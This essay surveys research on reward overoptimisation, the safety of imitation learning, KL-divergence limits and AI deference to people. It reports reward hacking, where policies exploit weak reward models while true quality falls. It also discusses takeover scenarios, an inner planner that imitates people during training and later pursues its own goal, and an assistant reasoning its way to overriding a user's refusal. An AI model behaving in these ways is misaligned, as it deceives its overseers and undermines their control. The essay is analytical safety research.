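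Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same kind of curve fits methods such as DPO, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid overoptimisation.

The same problem appears in newer systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The reward came from a weaker language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the weaker judge kept rising, to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but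 a constant bias would not make its scores fall while the weaker judge's scores rise.

Yang and colleagues then hid a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always work. Hiding about half of the criteria reduced the fall on the science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on new human feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

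A flawed reward model does not necessarily produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors about the highest-scoring answers cause most of the damage. A reward model that ranks the best tenth of answers correctly can be nearly as useful as a perfect one, even if it misjudges the rest.

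The amount of human data limits how far it makes sense to optimise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Once K is larger than about ln M, the data cannot support further gains. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 more nats. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, the best achievable score grew with M much as the formula predicts.

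### The case for copying

Christiano writes in *Against mimicry* that the main attraction of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this idea to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept extinction. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it is unlikely to take control and let humanity die out, which would be a very poor imitation of a person.

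One reader discussing Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what a person, or a copy of one, would do with far more power. The reader still thought that imitators were probably safe, but only because copying was unlikely to make them that powerful.

Another reader pointed out that some people want mass death, and that a model that imitates them could be dangerous. A defender of the paper replied that such people are unlikely to be able to train the most powerful models. But data pooled from many people will still include some harmful behaviour. If one recorded decision in 10,000 was malicious, a perfect clone making a million decisions a day would make about 100 malicious ones.

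Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raises a different objection. People plan, so a good imitator probably has to learn something like their planning. It will not learn this planning exactly, and the errors could matter. For example, a person might look a few months ahead, while the copy plans without any time limit and so finds reasons to gather power that the person would not have. Krueger is unsure how serious this problem is and notes that the errors might be harmless.

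Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is easy to tell apart from ruthless, optimal planning, and that training favours whichever explanation fits all the data. They also argue that working out what a planner would do differs from carrying out a plan. An imitator may calculate how a person would try to make money, but it uses the result only to predict her next action.

A related worry is that a planner inside the network might imitate people during training only to avoid being changed, and pursue its own goal later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner would not make the predictions more accurate, so training would tend to gradually remove it. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

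These replies are most convincing where the imitator has plenty of data. In unfamiliar situations, an imitator can fail despite a low error rate on the recordings, as the cloned cars do when they drift off the road. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* points out that people may not be safe in such situations either. An imitator's errors there can still kill someone, but because no search selected those errors, they are unlikely to be part of an effective plan.

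### When the machine cannot match the person

Some methods that appear to optimise a reward actually copy the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, matches the demonstrator's feature totals. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano points out that its "reward" is a classifier that distinguishes the human's behaviour from that of the copies made so far. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy whose behaviour the classifier labels as human. Christiano concludes that the result will never outperform the demonstrator and will reproduce every quirk that the features can measure.

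This can go wrong if the machine can't do something the person does. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, but the program can't learn to collect one. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The program then spends the game trying to collect stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in another way.

Plain copying has the same weakness. In another of Christiano's examples, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. The robot minimises its KL divergence from the person by failing every time, which gives a divergence of ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3 nats. If it ever succeeds slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that.

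In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person perform the task in a way the machine can copy, for example by stacking blocks slowly. Only the person then chooses actions for their effects on the world, which he thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. However, the method works only for tasks that the person and the machine can do in the same way.

### Optimising a reward while staying close to an imitator

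Chatbot developers often combine the two approaches by training an imitator to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ imitator),

where β sets the price of moving away from the imitator. An alternative is to set a fixed limit on the divergence.

A limit on KL divergence from the imitator allows larger changes in behaviour than one might expect. If the imitator takes some action once in a thousand times, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of only ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, and one that takes it half of the time has a divergence of about 2.8 nats. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy can always take an action that the imitator takes about once in 22,000 times.

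But the policy can't do anything the imitator gives zero probability, because the divergence would be infinite. Some other measures of distance don't rule this out. Total variation distance, for instance, depends on how much probability has moved, so a limit of 0.01 lets a policy do, in 1% of cases, something people would never do.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not increase the true reward at any given KL divergence.

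A small divergence can also accompany a large loss of quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the reward was rising and the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. If the logged divergence was an average per token, as is common, the total for a 500-token answer at step 45 would be about 3.6 nats, which is enough for large changes.

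Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the size of the rarest errors matters. Suppose one in a billion of the original model's answers gets a score of a million by mistake. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats from the original model, while the rest of its answers are no better than before. They prove that such failures are possible whenever the reward model's errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough. If large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, a KL penalty can work well. The two reward models they tested did not appear to be heavy-tailed, but they warn that future ones might be.

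### "Don't do anything I wouldn't do"

A KL limit keeps a policy close to the imitator, which may still differ from the people it imitates. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this difference could make the limit unreliable for a very capable optimiser. They consider an ideal learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the recordings and gives more weight to simpler ones. Their proof works as follows:

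1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave that fits the recordings.
2. Another hypothesis is that people behave this way until some event that has never happened before, and after that do whatever earns the most reward.
3. The two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so the recordings can't count against the second.
4. The second takes only slightly longer to write down, so the learner must give it some probability.
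5. Once the event happens, an optimiser can act as the second hypothesis predicts, at a limited cost in KL divergence.

If the addition in step 2 takes 20 bits to write down, it makes the hypothesis about a million times less likely, and the total penalty is at most 20 × ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats. This bound does not depend on how long the optimiser then acts, or on how safely the people behaved. More recordings help very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

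Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, with an empty reply counted as neutral. When the teacher could diverge from the original model by up to 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from starting the silence, after which the original model also predicted silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the original model over the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

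A divergence of ten nats should be enough for the policy to adopt a behaviour only if the imitator shows that behaviour at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often, so the policy had probably moved further from people than from the imitator. They recommend tracking the total divergence over a conversation, because such a change can be missed in the average per token.

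The experiment tests only part of the theory. The proof requires the teacher's silence to be simple because it maximises reward, but in the experiment it was simple for another reason. The proof also assumes an ideal learner that no computer can run.

Their remedy is an imitator that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then uses 0.6 and 0.1, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true model is among those it considers, an action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, so any finite KL limit rules it out. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already shown that such an imitator needs help less and less often,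 but nobody yet knows how to build a good practical version.

Readers discussing Cohen and colleagues' paper on the forum LessWrong also objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants a machine to do what people can't. One reader doubted that this limit is specific to imitation, arguing that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too. Another replied that people can judge results well beyond their own abilities, and would reward a cure for malaria, for example, even if it involved steps they would never have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

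Another commenter, on *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suspects that the penalty mainly keeps each sentence natural. If so, a model could still write convincing paragraphs that lead to a harmful plan.

### Staying uncertain and deferring to people

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote Cohen and colleagues' paper, has proposed that a machine should aim to do what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. It should treat their instructions and objections as evidence of what they want, and never treat its inferred reward as final.

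Suppose an assistant is considering cancelling its user's weekly grocery order. It estimates a 60% chance that cancelling is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −8. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 points on average. If it asks and she always answers correctly, it cancels only when that helps, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask, and to accept a refusal, without a separate rule requiring it to obey.

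The assistant has less reason to ask her if she makes mistakes. If she answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 9.2e points, which falls below 2.8 once e exceeds about 35%. The assistant also has less reason to ask when it is more confident. If it is 95% sure that cancelling would help, it does better to ignore her once she is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an agent that assumes the worst when it is uncertain and can leave decisions to a human mentor. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor while deferring to the mentor less and less often. Unlike an imitator, the agent might do much better than the mentor, but they support this only with informal arguments and a toy example.

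Deferring to people is therefore only as reliable as the machine's model of them. If the assistant wrongly believes that its user refuses out of habit, it will treat her objections as mistakes and cancel the order anyway. If it believes that she never makes mistakes, it will accept a refusal based on a misunderstanding. It can't tell which is true just by watching her, because any behaviour fits many combinations of wants and mistakes. If the rewards it considers possible don't include her real one, more evidence may make it more confident in a wrong one and less likely to ask.
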